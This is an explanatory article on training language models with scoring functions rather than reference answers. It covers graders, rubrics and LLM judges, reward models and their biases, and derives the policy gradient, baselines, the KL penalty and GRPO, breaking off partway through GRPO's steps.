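# Input-evaluation pairs: training AI models on scoring functions instead of correct answers

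## What is an input-evaluation pair?

An input-evaluation pair is a training example for an AI model that consists of an input and a scoring function. The input is what the model responds to, such as a question or a request for code. The scoring function is any procedure that takes the input and a possible output and returns a number for how good that output is. The pair doesn't include an output for the model to imitate. In the most common form of training on these pairs, the model produces outputs, the scoring function rates them, and a training algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

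Developers use such examples mainly in post-training, which follows a language model's initial training on huge amounts of text. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 as the first models trained successfully by having a program check whether each answer is correct. The rest of the industry soon adopted this method.

### The model as a policy

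Given an input $x$, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output $y$. This probability is usually written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model generates an output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Researchers call such a distribution a policy. The word comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing actions. *Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) used it for a classifier that builds an output step by step, because the classifier's earlier choices affect its later inputs. The same is true of a language model, since every token it produces becomes part of the input for the next.

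An ordinary training example is a pair $(x, y^*)$, where $x$ is an input and $y^*$ is the ground-truth output, the one labelled as correct. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of $y^*$, normally by minimising $-\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$. The example contains no information about any other output except that it is not $y^*$.

An input-evaluation pair is $(x, s)$, where $s$ gives every possible output a number $s(y)$. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model samples an output, the output receives its score, called the reward, and training changes $\theta$ to raise the average reward:

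$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,s(y)\,]$$

Whoever writes $s$ need not know a single good output. A programmer can write tests for a program that nobody has written yet.

### A correct answer as a special case

Any ordinary example converts into an input-evaluation pair. Take $(x, y^*)$ and let $s(y)$ be 1 if $y = y^*$ and 0 otherwise. Only one output now earns anything, so the average reward is simply the probability of producing it:

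$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, s(y) = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

SFT maximises the logarithm of that same probability. The logarithm rises whenever the probability does, so for a single example the two methods have the same optimum, a model that always answers $y^*$. In this sense a correct answer is a scoring function, though a very coarse one that gives every other answer the same score.

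SFT and RL take different routes to the endpoint, however. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares their gradients, which are the directions and sizes of the changes each method makes to the weights. The paper uses importance sampling to rewrite the SFT gradient, an average over stored answers, as an average over the model's own outputs. Importance sampling reweights samples from one distribution to stand in for samples from another. The result has the same form as the RL gradient with the exact-match score as the reward, but with an additional factor of $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of one in a million, SFT's gradient is a million times larger than the gradient of the average reward. *GFT* (2026) repeats the derivation and describes SFT as a degenerate case of RL, because the reward is zero for everything except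 an exact match.

The additional factor makes SFT practical. Suppose a correct answer is 100 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 30%, so the whole answer has a probability of about $10^{-52}$. A model that learned only from its own samples would never produce this answer, and every reward would be zero. SFT avoids this problem because the example supplies the output. So the equivalence is about what the two examples mean and is not a recommendation to run RL with an exact-match score on long answers.

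Wu and colleagues argue that the factor is also harmful, because the answers to which the model gives the lowest probability change its weights the most. To cancel the factor, they multiplied the loss on each token by the probability the model gave that token. They then trained several models on 100,000 mathematics examples. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with ordinary SFT and to 31.6% with the correction. The experiment doesn't quite test the equation, because the factor in the derivation involves the probability of the whole output, while Wu and colleagues corrected token by token to keep the arithmetic stable. The result is stronger evidence that unlikely tokens have too much influence in SFT than it is for the RL explanation of why they do.

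Converting in the other direction, from a scoring function to a correct answer, is harder because someone has to find a top-scoring output, and there may be many. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for the company's cloud customers, has an example in which the model must place arithmetic signs between the digits 1 to 9 to make 100. The stored solution adds the digits from 1 to 7 and then adds 8 × 9, but 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 × 8 + 9 also equals 100. A scoring function that compares the answer with the stored text gives this second solution a zero, while one that does the arithmetic gives full marks to any valid solution. Microsoft's service allows both kinds.

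### A worked example

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* is a guide to a similar service, through which customers could train one of OpenAI's models on their own data. It contrasts the method with training on fixed "correct" answers and works through a complete example. A fictional company called Copernicus wants a model to answer questions about its security practices. The model must return two fields: a label called `compliant`, which can be "yes", "no" or "needs review", and a short `explanation` based on the company's written policy. One row of the training data looks like this:

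| Field in the row | Content | What uses it |
|---|---|---|
| `messages` | "Do you have a dedicated security team?" | The model in training |
| `compliant` | "yes" | The label grader |
| `explanation` | "A dedicated security team follows strict protocols for handling incidents." | The explanation grader |

"Grader" is OpenAI's word for a scoring function, and this example has two of them. The label grader is a string check: it returns 1 if the model's label is identical to the one in the row and 0 if it is not. The explanation grader is a judge, a language model that applies scoring instructions to an output. Here the judge is GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Its instructions contain the Copernicus policy, a five-step scale from 0 to 1 and some graded sample answers, followed by the explanation in the row and the one that the model has just written. A formula combines the two results:

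reward = 0.5 × compliant + 0.5 × explanation

Suppose the model answers "yes" and explains that Copernicus has a security team for incidents, but leaves out the strict protocols. The label scores 1. The judge gives the explanation 0.75, the score for mostly correct answers with minor omissions. The reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875. The same explanation with the label "no" would get 0.375, and the right label with a fabricated explanation would get 0.5. An exact-match score would give all three answers zero, so it could not rank them.

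The row looks a lot like an SFT example because it still contains good answers, but the graders use these as references and the model never trains to copy them. A model can earn a high score with wording quite unlike the reference, though how high is a little unclear. Read literally, the 0.75 step also covers slight rewording that keeps the meaning, yet one of the guide's sample answers is a paraphrase that scores a full 1.0. A judge using this scoring function has to resolve that ambiguity.

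The reference explanation also indicates what the customer asked, which the judge's instructions don't include. Without the reference, the judge could still check an explanation against the Copernicus policy, but it couldn't tell whether the explanation should be about the security team or data encryption.

OpenAI is winding this service down. According to its *Deprecations* page, the company closed the service on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and will accept no new training jobs after 6 January 2027. It also set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini, the only model the guide lists as supported. Microsoft documents the same data format and nearly the same graders for its own customers, who can use them with o4-mini and, by invitation, GPT-5.

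### Preference pairs and logged scores

Two other kinds of training data also record judgements of quality, and both are easy to confuse with an input-evaluation pair.

A preference pair is an input with two outputs, one of them marked as better. It usually does not record how much better that output is, and it provides no score for any other output the model writes.

Developers can, however, turn many preference pairs into a scoring function by training a reward model on them. A reward model learns from human or AI comparisons to predict which outputs people (or the AI) would prefer, and it returns a number for any output. OpenAI used this method for its 2022 model InstructGPT. As Lambert recounts, OpenAI trained a reward model on compared outputs for about 33,000 prompts. It then ran RL on 31,000 prompts, with the model writing responses and the reward model scoring them. Each prompt in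 the RL stage formed an input-evaluation pair with the reward model, which served as the scoring function. Some writers call this kind of scoring function a preference metric because it expresses what someone prefers.

A logged score records an input, one output and the number that the output received, as in "This answer earned 0.875." It is a single value of the scoring function, so it is of little help in grading a new answer.

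*RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) uses separate notation for a scoring function and a recorded score. In the experiment, one model learns to write prompts for another. A task is a set of questions together with a verifier $R(q, y)$, a program that returns 1 or 0 for any response $y$ to a question $q$. A trace is a triple $(q, y, r)$, where $r$ is the score that response received. The prompt-writing model reads ten traces and writes a new prompt based on the other model's mistakes in them. The other model then answers the same ten questions again under that prompt, and its accuracy is the prompt-writing model's reward. Those answers are new, so no trace contains their scores, and training needs the verifier to compute them.

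### One function per input, or one for all

The Copernicus row contains no scoring code because the graders are in a separate configuration that applies to the whole dataset. This configuration has placeholders that the system fills in each time it scores an output. OpenAI's *Graders* explains that some placeholders draw on the row and others on the model's output. For another row, with a question about outside security audits and the reference label "needs review", the same string check therefore gives 1 to "needs review" and 0 to "yes". The scoring function for row $i$ is $s_i(y) = g(z_i, y)$, where $g$ is the shared configuration and $z_i$ is the reference material in the row.

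A reward model takes sharing further by using one function, $r(x, y)$, for every input, so the dataset can consist of prompts alone. For any fixed prompt $x$, $r(x, \cdot)$ is a scoring function $s$, so the notation $(x, s)$ still applies.

At the opposite extreme, each input has its own function. This is common with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for judging outputs. Lambert reproduces a ten-criterion rubric for a museum curator's request for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. One criterion requires exactly five distinct artefacts, and another requires each to come from a different culture and period. Tags mark some criteria as hard rules and others as looser principles. Most of these criteria would be useless for grading responses to any other request. Writing a rubric for every prompt costs money, so developers often start from a general rubric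 for a whole field and have a language model fill in the details for each prompt.

The distinction between a shared scoring function and a separate function for each input is mathematically minor. Fixing the input turns a shared function into a function for that input, and a lookup table combines separate functions into a shared one. The difference matters in practice for inputs that nobody prepared for. A reward model will return a score for a new question, though the score may not be any good, while the curator's rubric is no use for a question it wasn't written for.

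### Cost-sensitive classification

The idea is older than language models. In ordinary classification, a model picks a label from a fixed list, and each training example pairs an input with the correct label. In cost-sensitive classification, each example pairs an input with a cost for every label, and the goal is to train a classifier with the lowest expected cost. Daumé and colleagues write the example as an input and a vector of costs $c$, one per class. *Unsupervised Search-based Structured Prediction* (2009) gives the same definition, in which $c_k$ is the cost of predicting class $k$, and cites 2005 work by Beygelzimer and colleagues. Negating the costs turns them into scores: $s(y) = -c_y$.

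With the Copernicus labels, costs can show that one mistake is worse than another. Suppose the right label is "needs review". A wrong "no" might lose the company a sale, while a wrong "yes" promises the customer a protection that may not exist. A cost-sensitive example could assign a cost of 0 to "needs review", 1 to "no" and 5 to "yes". OpenAI's string check gives both mistakes a score of 0. An ordinary example is again a special case, with a cost of 0 for the right label and 1 for every other label.

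Daumé and colleagues extended the definition from short lists of labels to outputs with many parts, such as the grammatical structure of a sentence. In their example, the input is a sentence, and every possible parse tree has a cost that measures how much it differs from the true tree. As in the Copernicus example, the evaluation uses a reference answer to score every candidate.

Such a list of costs would be too long to write out in full. An output made of 20 yes-or-no choices has more than a million possible versions. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible outputs of 100 tokens. The costs therefore have to be computed on demand, so Daumé and colleagues require a loss function that a computer can evaluate for any sequence of predictions.

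Their algorithm, SEARN, uses that function to break the large problem into small ones. It builds an output one choice at a time. At each point it tries every choice, lets the current policy complete the output, and measures the loss of the result. The cost of a choice is the difference between its expected loss and that of the best choice. Each point yields one cost-sensitive example. SEARN trains a new classifier on all of these examples, blends it with the old policy, and starts again. In the Copernicus example, the entire answer gets one score, which doesn't show which words were responsible for it.

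### What the practice is called

"Input-evaluation pair" describes the data and is not an established term. Most existing names refer to the training method or the source of the scores. OpenAI and Microsoft sell the method as reinforcement fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means that the scores come from a reward model trained on people's comparisons. When the scores come from rubrics, researchers use the term "rubrics as rewards". The scoring function is called a "grader", "verifier", "reward function" or "reward model", depending on who built it and how.

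When a program computes the score, the method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert, who was on the team that coined the name, writes that it was originally going to be "RL with Ground Truth rewards". That name didn't fit well enough because, while a mathematics problem may have one true answer to compare against, a coding task can have many correct solutions, and tests can verify them without containing any.

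## What can serve as the scoring function, and who writes it?

Developers mostly use four kinds of scoring function, listed here from the least judgment to the most: exact match, test suites, rubrics with a judge, and reward models. Exact match only compares strings, so it needs no judgment, while a reward model relies entirely on judgment learned from examples.

### Exact match

Exact-match scoring requires each example to include the reference answer and usually a rule for finding the final answer in a longer response. Scoring a response this way takes almost no compute. A formula can also use the reference answer to score the model's stated confidence.

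Most errors come from comparing too literally, as when a string check rejects "0.5" because the stored answer is "1/2". Developers can reduce this problem by converting answers to a standard form first. Correct answers reached by flawed steps are harder to deal with. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call this "spurious reasoning" in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. Exact matching ignores the steps, so a model that guesses on yes-or-no questions gets full marks about half the time.

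### Test suites

A test suite runs the model's code and checks the results. In one experiment in *Aligning Autoresearch*, a Meta paper by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), the simpler examples consist of a programming problem and a list of assertions. An assertion is a checkable statement, such as "sorting [3, 1, 2] gives [1, 2, 3]". The reward is the fraction of assertions that hold.

Other examples ask for a bug fix in a code repository, and these need much more storage. Each one includes a description of the problem, a copy of the faulty repository, an environment that can run it, tests that the fix should make pass, and tests that already pass. The reward is the fraction of failing tests that the model's patch makes pass, but it drops to zero if any test that used to pass now fails. For example, a patch that makes three of four failing tests pass gets 0.75, or 0 if it also causes a previously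 passing test of the login page to fail.

Each score takes the computer time needed to run the code. The score can be wrong because a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody thought to include. Tests can also be too strict, for example by requiring a function name that isn't in the problem statement.

Running code seems much more reliable than asking a language model whether it works. Li and colleagues normally kept a training task only if a weak model scored at most 40% on its tests and a strong model scored at least 70%. Training on these tasks raised a model's average score on three coding benchmarks from 21.0 to 34.0. When a language model assessed the answers instead, the trained model averaged 25.0.

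### Rubrics with a judge

No program can tell whether medical advice is complete or an essay is well organised, so a judge applies a rubric instead. The example stores the rubric's criteria and their weights. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, give the usual formula, the weighted sum of satisfied criteria divided by the total weight:

$$s(y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i b_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $b_i$ is 1 if the output meets it and 0 if not. A program can check some criteria, such as a word limit, while the judge decides the rest.

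Many rubrics also have negative criteria, which describe faults. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for an open-source version of a medical benchmark, gives the example of a woman with type 2 diabetes whose doctor wants her to start insulin, but who is afraid of needles. The table applies the example's rubric to two possible answers.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
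| Explains why patients need insulin | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives safety monitoring instructions | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 | Yes | No |
| Recommends consulting a professional about doses | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Fabricates clinical information | −8 | No | Yes |
| Is too technical | −2 | No | No |
| **Total** | | **22** | **8** |

The divisor is 22, the sum of the positive points only. Answer A scores 22/22 = 1 and answer B scores 8/22 = 0.36. If the divisor also included the negative points, it would be 12, and answer A would score 22/12 = 1.83.

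An answer with serious faults can have a total below zero. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, present software for rubric scoring that limits every score to the range from 0 to 1:

$$s(y) = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\!\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i b_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Clipping removes the differences between bad answers. An answer that only fabricates information totals −8, and one that also explains why patients need insulin totals −3, but both score 0. Inspect Evals lets individual scores go negative and clips only the average. If a rubric has only negative criteria, the divisor would be zero, so Autorubric starts the score at 1 and subtracts the share of penalty points that the answer incurs.

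*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rewords each fault as a criterion that rewards avoiding it. "Fabricates clinical information" at −8 becomes "avoids fabricating clinical information" at +8. All weights are then positive, so the original formula works again. Answer A scores 32/32 and answer B scores 18/32 = 0.56. The ranking is the same as without clipping, but a blank answer now gets 10/32 = 0.31 for avoiding both faults.

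Rubric scores take a lot of compute because the judge usually considers each criterion in a separate call. With 15 criteria and eight sampled answers, a single input takes 120 calls. To reduce the compute needed, Xie and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict GPT-4o's verdicts from the internal activations of a model with 1.7 billion parameters. RL with this classifier as the judge raised another model's rubric score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. With an ordinary 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts, the score rose to 0.594 and judging took 10.7 times as long.

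Judges make systematic errors. According to Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, they favor longer answers, answers in a certain position and their own writing, and they have trouble with questions they can't solve. Judges also differ in how strict they are. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with human labels on 100 verdicts. All 25 of DeepSeek-V3.1's errors were too lenient, while 13 of Claude Sonnet 4's 14 errors were too strict. Replacing the judge therefore changes the scoring function even if the rubric stays the same.

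The wording of the criteria also matters. A judge can check whether an answer "explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" just by reading it, but has to know the science if the criterion asks for "a scientifically accurate explanation". Zhang and colleagues found that judges agreed more on criteria that contained the necessary knowledge, though they had only 59 verdicts on criteria that didn't.

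### Separate verdicts or one overall score

A developer can also show the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single number instead of adding up separate verdicts. This takes one call per answer. Rao and Callison-Burch prefer separate verdicts because a judge that considers everything together may let one quality affect how it scores another. Separate verdicts also show which criteria an answer failed and which ones judges apply inconsistently.

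In a sum, each criterion counts for the same amount whatever else is in the answer. Answer B keeps its 7 points for safety instructions even if the information it made up makes them dangerous. Overlapping criteria also penalise one mistake twice. A judge that gives an overall score can allow for both problems, but nobody can then verify how it weighed the criteria. The overall score did best in the experiments in Scale AI's *Rubrics as Rewards*, so the theoretical advantages of separate verdicts don't settle which method is better.

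### Reward models

A reward model needs nothing stored with the input, because its standards are in its own weights. As Liu, Xu and colleagues, in *OpenRubrics*, explain, standard reward models use the Bradley–Terry framework, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the first output is the preferred one:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

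Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made more probable. An output that scores 2 points higher than another has an 88% probability of being chosen over it. Adding 10 to every score for an input would not change these probabilities, so a score of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores for the same input.

Most of the work comes at the start, when people or an AI compare outputs. After that, one pass through the reward model scores an output. Its errors are hard to diagnose because there are no criteria to inspect. Li and colleagues at Meta argue that a reward model trained on non-experts' rankings is limited by what those people can recognise, which makes it least reliable on expert work. Length is another common problem. When Zhang and colleagues ran RL with a public reward model, the answers grew so long that they exceeded the benchmarks' length limits. The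 score on difficult prompts from ArenaHard, a test of response quality, fell from 71.0 to 25.8. A length penalty brought it back to 71.4.

### Who writes rubrics

The best-known rubrics by human experts are in HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test models on medical conversations. According to Inspect Evals, 262 physicians across 60 countries helped build it, and each of its 5,000 conversations has its own rubric. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in all, or nearly ten per conversation, according to the National Law Review. Of these criteria, 39% concern completeness, 33% concern accuracy, and only 8% concern how clearly the answer communicates.

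General rubrics save labour but seem to work less well than rubrics written for a single input. In *RubricRAG* (2026), human-written rubrics for a specific question identified the good response better than less specific ones did. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which reports Scale AI's experiments, also found that a fixed list of generic criteria did worse as a reward. Some companies pay experts to write rubrics for training. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), Mehta, Panavas and colleagues describe such work at the data company Surge AI and say the quality of the reward depends partly on how finely the criteria are divided.

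Models write the scoring functions in most large collections. For OpenRubrics, Liu and colleagues gave a model pairs of answers, with one already marked as better, and asked what distinguished them. One prompt asks for the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you." The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you" and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you." The model wrote a hard rule, which requires a negative sentence, and two principles, one of which is to preserve the original meaning. Both answers satisfy the hard rule, but only the preferred one satisfies that principle.

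Liu and colleagues then showed the model each rubric with the two answers and kept the rubric only if the model chose the preferred answer again. This removes rubrics that lead the model to the wrong answer, but it is less effective at removing useless ones, because a model that guesses between two answers will be right half the time.

RubricHub is larger, with about 110,000 pairs of questions and rubrics. Li and colleagues at the carmaker Li Auto produced it in three stages:

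1. A model writes criteria for a question with a sample answer in view, which keeps the criteria relevant.
2. The same step with other models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, yields more criteria, and a model merges them all into one rubric.
3. A model studies two excellent answers and adds criteria that only an exceptional answer would meet. "Is the code correct?" might become a question about whether it handles a particular edge case efficiently.

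The third stage leaves models room to improve on the rubrics. Even Qwen3-235B, a strong open model, averaged only about 0.6 on the finished versions. To test whether the rubrics made a difference, Li and colleagues wrote new ones for the medical questions in the Rubrics as Rewards dataset. Training on the new rubrics gave a HealthBench score of 62.1, compared with 47.7 for the originals.

A fixed rubric becomes less useful as a model improves, because a criterion that every answer meets can't distinguish between them. Some developers therefore revise rubrics during training. DR Tulu, a 2025 project cited by Zhang and colleagues, trained a model to write long research reports using "evolving rubrics", which add criteria based on what the model currently writes and what it has found in its searches. In RubricHub's comparison, the 8-billion-parameter DR Tulu model scored 74.3 on a test of research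 questions, close to GPT-5's 77.6, but only 30.1 on IFEval, which tests whether models follow formatting instructions. Neither score isolates the effect of revising the rubrics.

### Vague questions and vague rubrics

Some questions are too broad to write a good rubric for. Good answers to "explain machine learning" could cover so many topics that the rubric writer must either choose some arbitrarily or use vague criteria like "is clear and accurate".

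Zhang and colleagues tried to solve this by rewriting the questions. One user had asked "how much testosterone level are safe in mens". When a model simply made the question more specific, it produced one about the upper limit of the normal range according to a 2018 guideline from the Endocrine Society. The rubric required the exact figure and an attribution to the guideline. The model in training had no way to look up the figure. All four of its sampled answers failed all six criteria, and RL can't learn from a set of answers with identical scores.

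For the second attempt, Zhang and colleagues extracted key points from the answers of several stronger models, then had a model build a scenario around one or two of them. In the new question, a sports medicine consultant must assess an Olympic powerlifter whose testosterone is 1,450 ng/dL. The rubric includes ruling out natural causes and considering outside sources of the hormone. This time, 10 of the 13 criteria distinguished between the sampled answers.

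The difference carried over to training. Before RL, the model scored 71.0 on ArenaHard's difficult prompts. Training with rubrics for the original questions reduced this to 68.6, while training on the rewritten questions raised it to 76.5. Training on scenarios written without the key points gave 73.6, so the complete failure in the testosterone case can't have been typical. A drawback of the method is that the model no longer trains on the vague questions people actually ask.

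### Checking a scoring function before use

The simplest check is to score an answer known to be good. In another part of the Meta paper, AI agents build benchmarks, each with a reference solution and its own grader. The software accepts a benchmark only if the reference solution scores at least 0.9. A lower score can reveal a bug in the grader or a requirement that nobody can meet. Scoring a bad answer is just as useful, and would have exposed the 0.31 given to a blank response to the woman with diabetes.

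A judge that applies a rubric also needs to be checked. HealthBench includes more than 60,000 examples for comparing a judge's verdicts with those of physicians. Xie and colleagues reviewed 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand and agreed with 90.9% of them, weighted by importance. Most disagreements were about softer qualities such as completeness and clarity. If agreement is too low, adding graded examples to the judge's instructions can help a little. On university chemistry answers, Rao and Callison-Burch raised a judge's agreement with human graders from 78.0% to 80.7% by adding five examples, which corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 others wrong.

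A judge may also give different verdicts when it scores the same answer more than once. *RAR^2* (2026) proposes asking for several verdicts on each criterion, using them to estimate how reliable the criterion is, and dropping unreliable criteria.

Finally, the scores have to vary. Zhang and colleagues kept only questions whose rubrics the untrained model passed between 20% and 50% of the time. Without this filter, the ArenaHard score fell from 76.5 to 69.7.

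Agreement between two judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because judges can share a bias.

### Judges that prefer AI writing

Meta found a bias toward AI-written text in a study published on a blog in September 2026 and then in the October paper by Li and colleagues. The researchers removed a section, such as the introduction, from a published computer science paper and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. A judge model then chose between the replacement and the original. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 were both writers and judges, and each judge saw every pair in both orders. The judges preferred the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the combination of writer and judge. When GPT-5.6 generated rubrics for the sections, the AI version scored higher every time.

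One flaw in the rubrics was that they listed specific claims and results from the paper. So a section that crammed in the whole paper met more criteria than an expert's introduction, which left most of the details for later.

To remedy this, Li and colleagues revised the instructions for generating rubrics. Over seven rounds, they used a model to examine cases where the AI section had outscored the expert's and generate better instructions. On papers that played no part in the revisions, the expert's score went from an average of 4.2 below the AI's to 2.76 above it. The new rubrics gave more credit for selecting material and staying within the purpose of the section.

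They then trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, with these rubrics as the reward. After the first round of training, the model did well on the rubrics it had trained on but scored 7.0 on a newly revised set, where the untrained model scored 10.4. A second round of training with both sets fixed this. On a scale where the human original gets 10, the final model's lowest score across three sets was 9.6, up from 8.1. The same approach helped much less with Wikipedia articles, where one round of training raised the score only from 2.7 to 4.0. Li and colleagues suspect that the judge was too weak.

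The method treats the expert's section as better and revises the instructions until that section scores higher, so it could end up rewarding signs of human authorship instead of quality. Li and colleagues told the model to avoid superficial clues. They have some evidence that it did, because the experts' lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for well-written papers but only 0.37 for poorly written ones.

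The evidence from human readers is thin. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that it consists of 38 judgments, 18 of them by researchers rating sections of their own papers. Readers preferred the trained model to the untrained one by 16 to 2 for papers and 19 to 1 for stories. These comparisons didn't include the expert originals, so they can't confirm that the judges were wrong to prefer the AI versions.

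## How does reinforcement learning turn scores into changed behaviour?

Reinforcement learning repeats a loop that OpenAI summarises as "sample, grade, update". The scores are numbers with no advice on how to improve an answer, but the algorithm still has to work out in which direction to adjust billions of weights.

### Improving a score without differentiating it

For one input $x$, the goal is still to maximise the average score of the model's own outputs, $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, s(y)$.

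Neural networks normally learn by differentiation, which means calculating how a small change in each weight would change the result. Many scoring functions have no useful derivative. For example, *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program does. Part of the score came from a verifier, a program that checks whether the specification is true of the code. The verifier's output jumps from fail to pass with no slope in between.

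Fortunately, the algorithm doesn't need that derivative, because the weights don't appear in $s$. A particular answer gets the same score whatever the weights are, and changing them only changes how often the model produces it. So only the probabilities need differentiating:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y s(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This sum covers every possible output, which is far too many to calculate. The identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$ turns it into an average that a few samples can estimate:

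$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, s(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\,[\,s(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,]$$

Here $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient, the list of derivatives with respect to each weight. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction that makes output $y$ more likely, and $s(y)$ sets how far to move in that direction. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over outputs sampled from the model. As Lambert shows, the log-probability of an output is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so ordinary deep-learning software can compute the direction. The whole expression is called the policy gradient, and REINFORCE is the simplest algorithm that uses it.

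The formula is easy to check on a model with a single weight, $\theta$. Suppose the model answers "yes" with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, currently 0.2, and otherwise answers "no". The derivative of the log-probability is $1 - p = 0.8$ for "yes" and $-p = -0.2$ for "no". If "yes" scores 1 and "no" scores 0, a sampled "yes" gives a gradient estimate of 0.8 and a sampled "no" gives 0. The average estimate is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Differentiating the average score directly gives $p(1-p)$, which is also 0.16.

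### Subtracting a baseline

Suppose instead that "yes" scores 11 and "no" scores 10. "Yes" is still better by one point, but a sampled "yes" now gives 11 × 0.8 = 8.8 and a sampled "no" gives 10 × −0.2 = −2. The average is still 0.16, but the individual estimates are far from it. Four times out of five, the model samples "no" and the update makes "no" more likely, because 10 is a positive number.

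Subtracting a baseline from every score fixes this. The average score is 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 10 = 10.2. With that as the baseline, "yes" gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and "no" gives −0.2 × −0.2 = 0.04. Both samples now move the weight in the right direction, and the average hasn't changed. It never does, because the probabilities of all outputs always sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\,[\,b(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,] = b(x)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b(x)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

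The baseline $b(x)$ can depend on the input but not on the sampled output. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the model's average score on the input as the best choice. The least noisy baseline is actually an average that weights each score by the squared size of its gradient, but the plain average is easier to estimate.

The score minus the baseline is the advantage. A positive advantage makes an output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

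### Staying near the starting model

Most descriptions of RL for language models add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually a frozen copy of the model from before RL:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\,[\,s(y)\,] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this difference is penalised. If training has made each token of a 200-token answer 5% more likely than it was at the start, the log ratio is 200 × log 1.05, or about 9.8. With $\beta$ = 0.01, the answer therefore loses about 0.1 from its score.

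Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) list three problems that the penalty is meant to limit in *A Comedy of Estimators*: drift in the model's language, over-optimisation of an imperfect score, and forgetting. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without the penalty, the objective doesn't refer to the starting model. The model could then lose any ability that the scores don't measure.

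Many developers leave the penalty out anyway. Lambert writes that it has become less common since the shift to verifiable rewards, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four papers that report better performance without it. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) calls removing it "often unwise" because the penalty helps prevent incoherent text, but acknowledges that it also limits how much training can change the model. Whether a penalty is needed probably depends on the scoring function. A reward model is reliable only for text similar to its training data, while a program that checks a number works equally well for any text.

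Some of the disagreement could also come from the software. Developers estimate the KL divergence from samples, and Shah and colleagues found that only one of four common estimators gives the correct gradient on average. Another has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise without restraining the model, and it made several training runs unstable. The version popularised by GRPO is also incorrect on average, though training with it was stable. An experiment that finds no benefit from "the KL penalty" may therefore have used an estimator with the wrong gradient.

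### GRPO step by step

A baseline requires an estimate of the model's average score on each input. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, trains a second model of similar size to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), dispensed with the second model and compared several answers to the same question. The algorithm has five steps:

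1. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to one input. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, and Huang and colleagues used eight.
2. The scoring function gives each answer a reward $r_i$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, which gives the advantage $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r)) / \text{std}(r)$.
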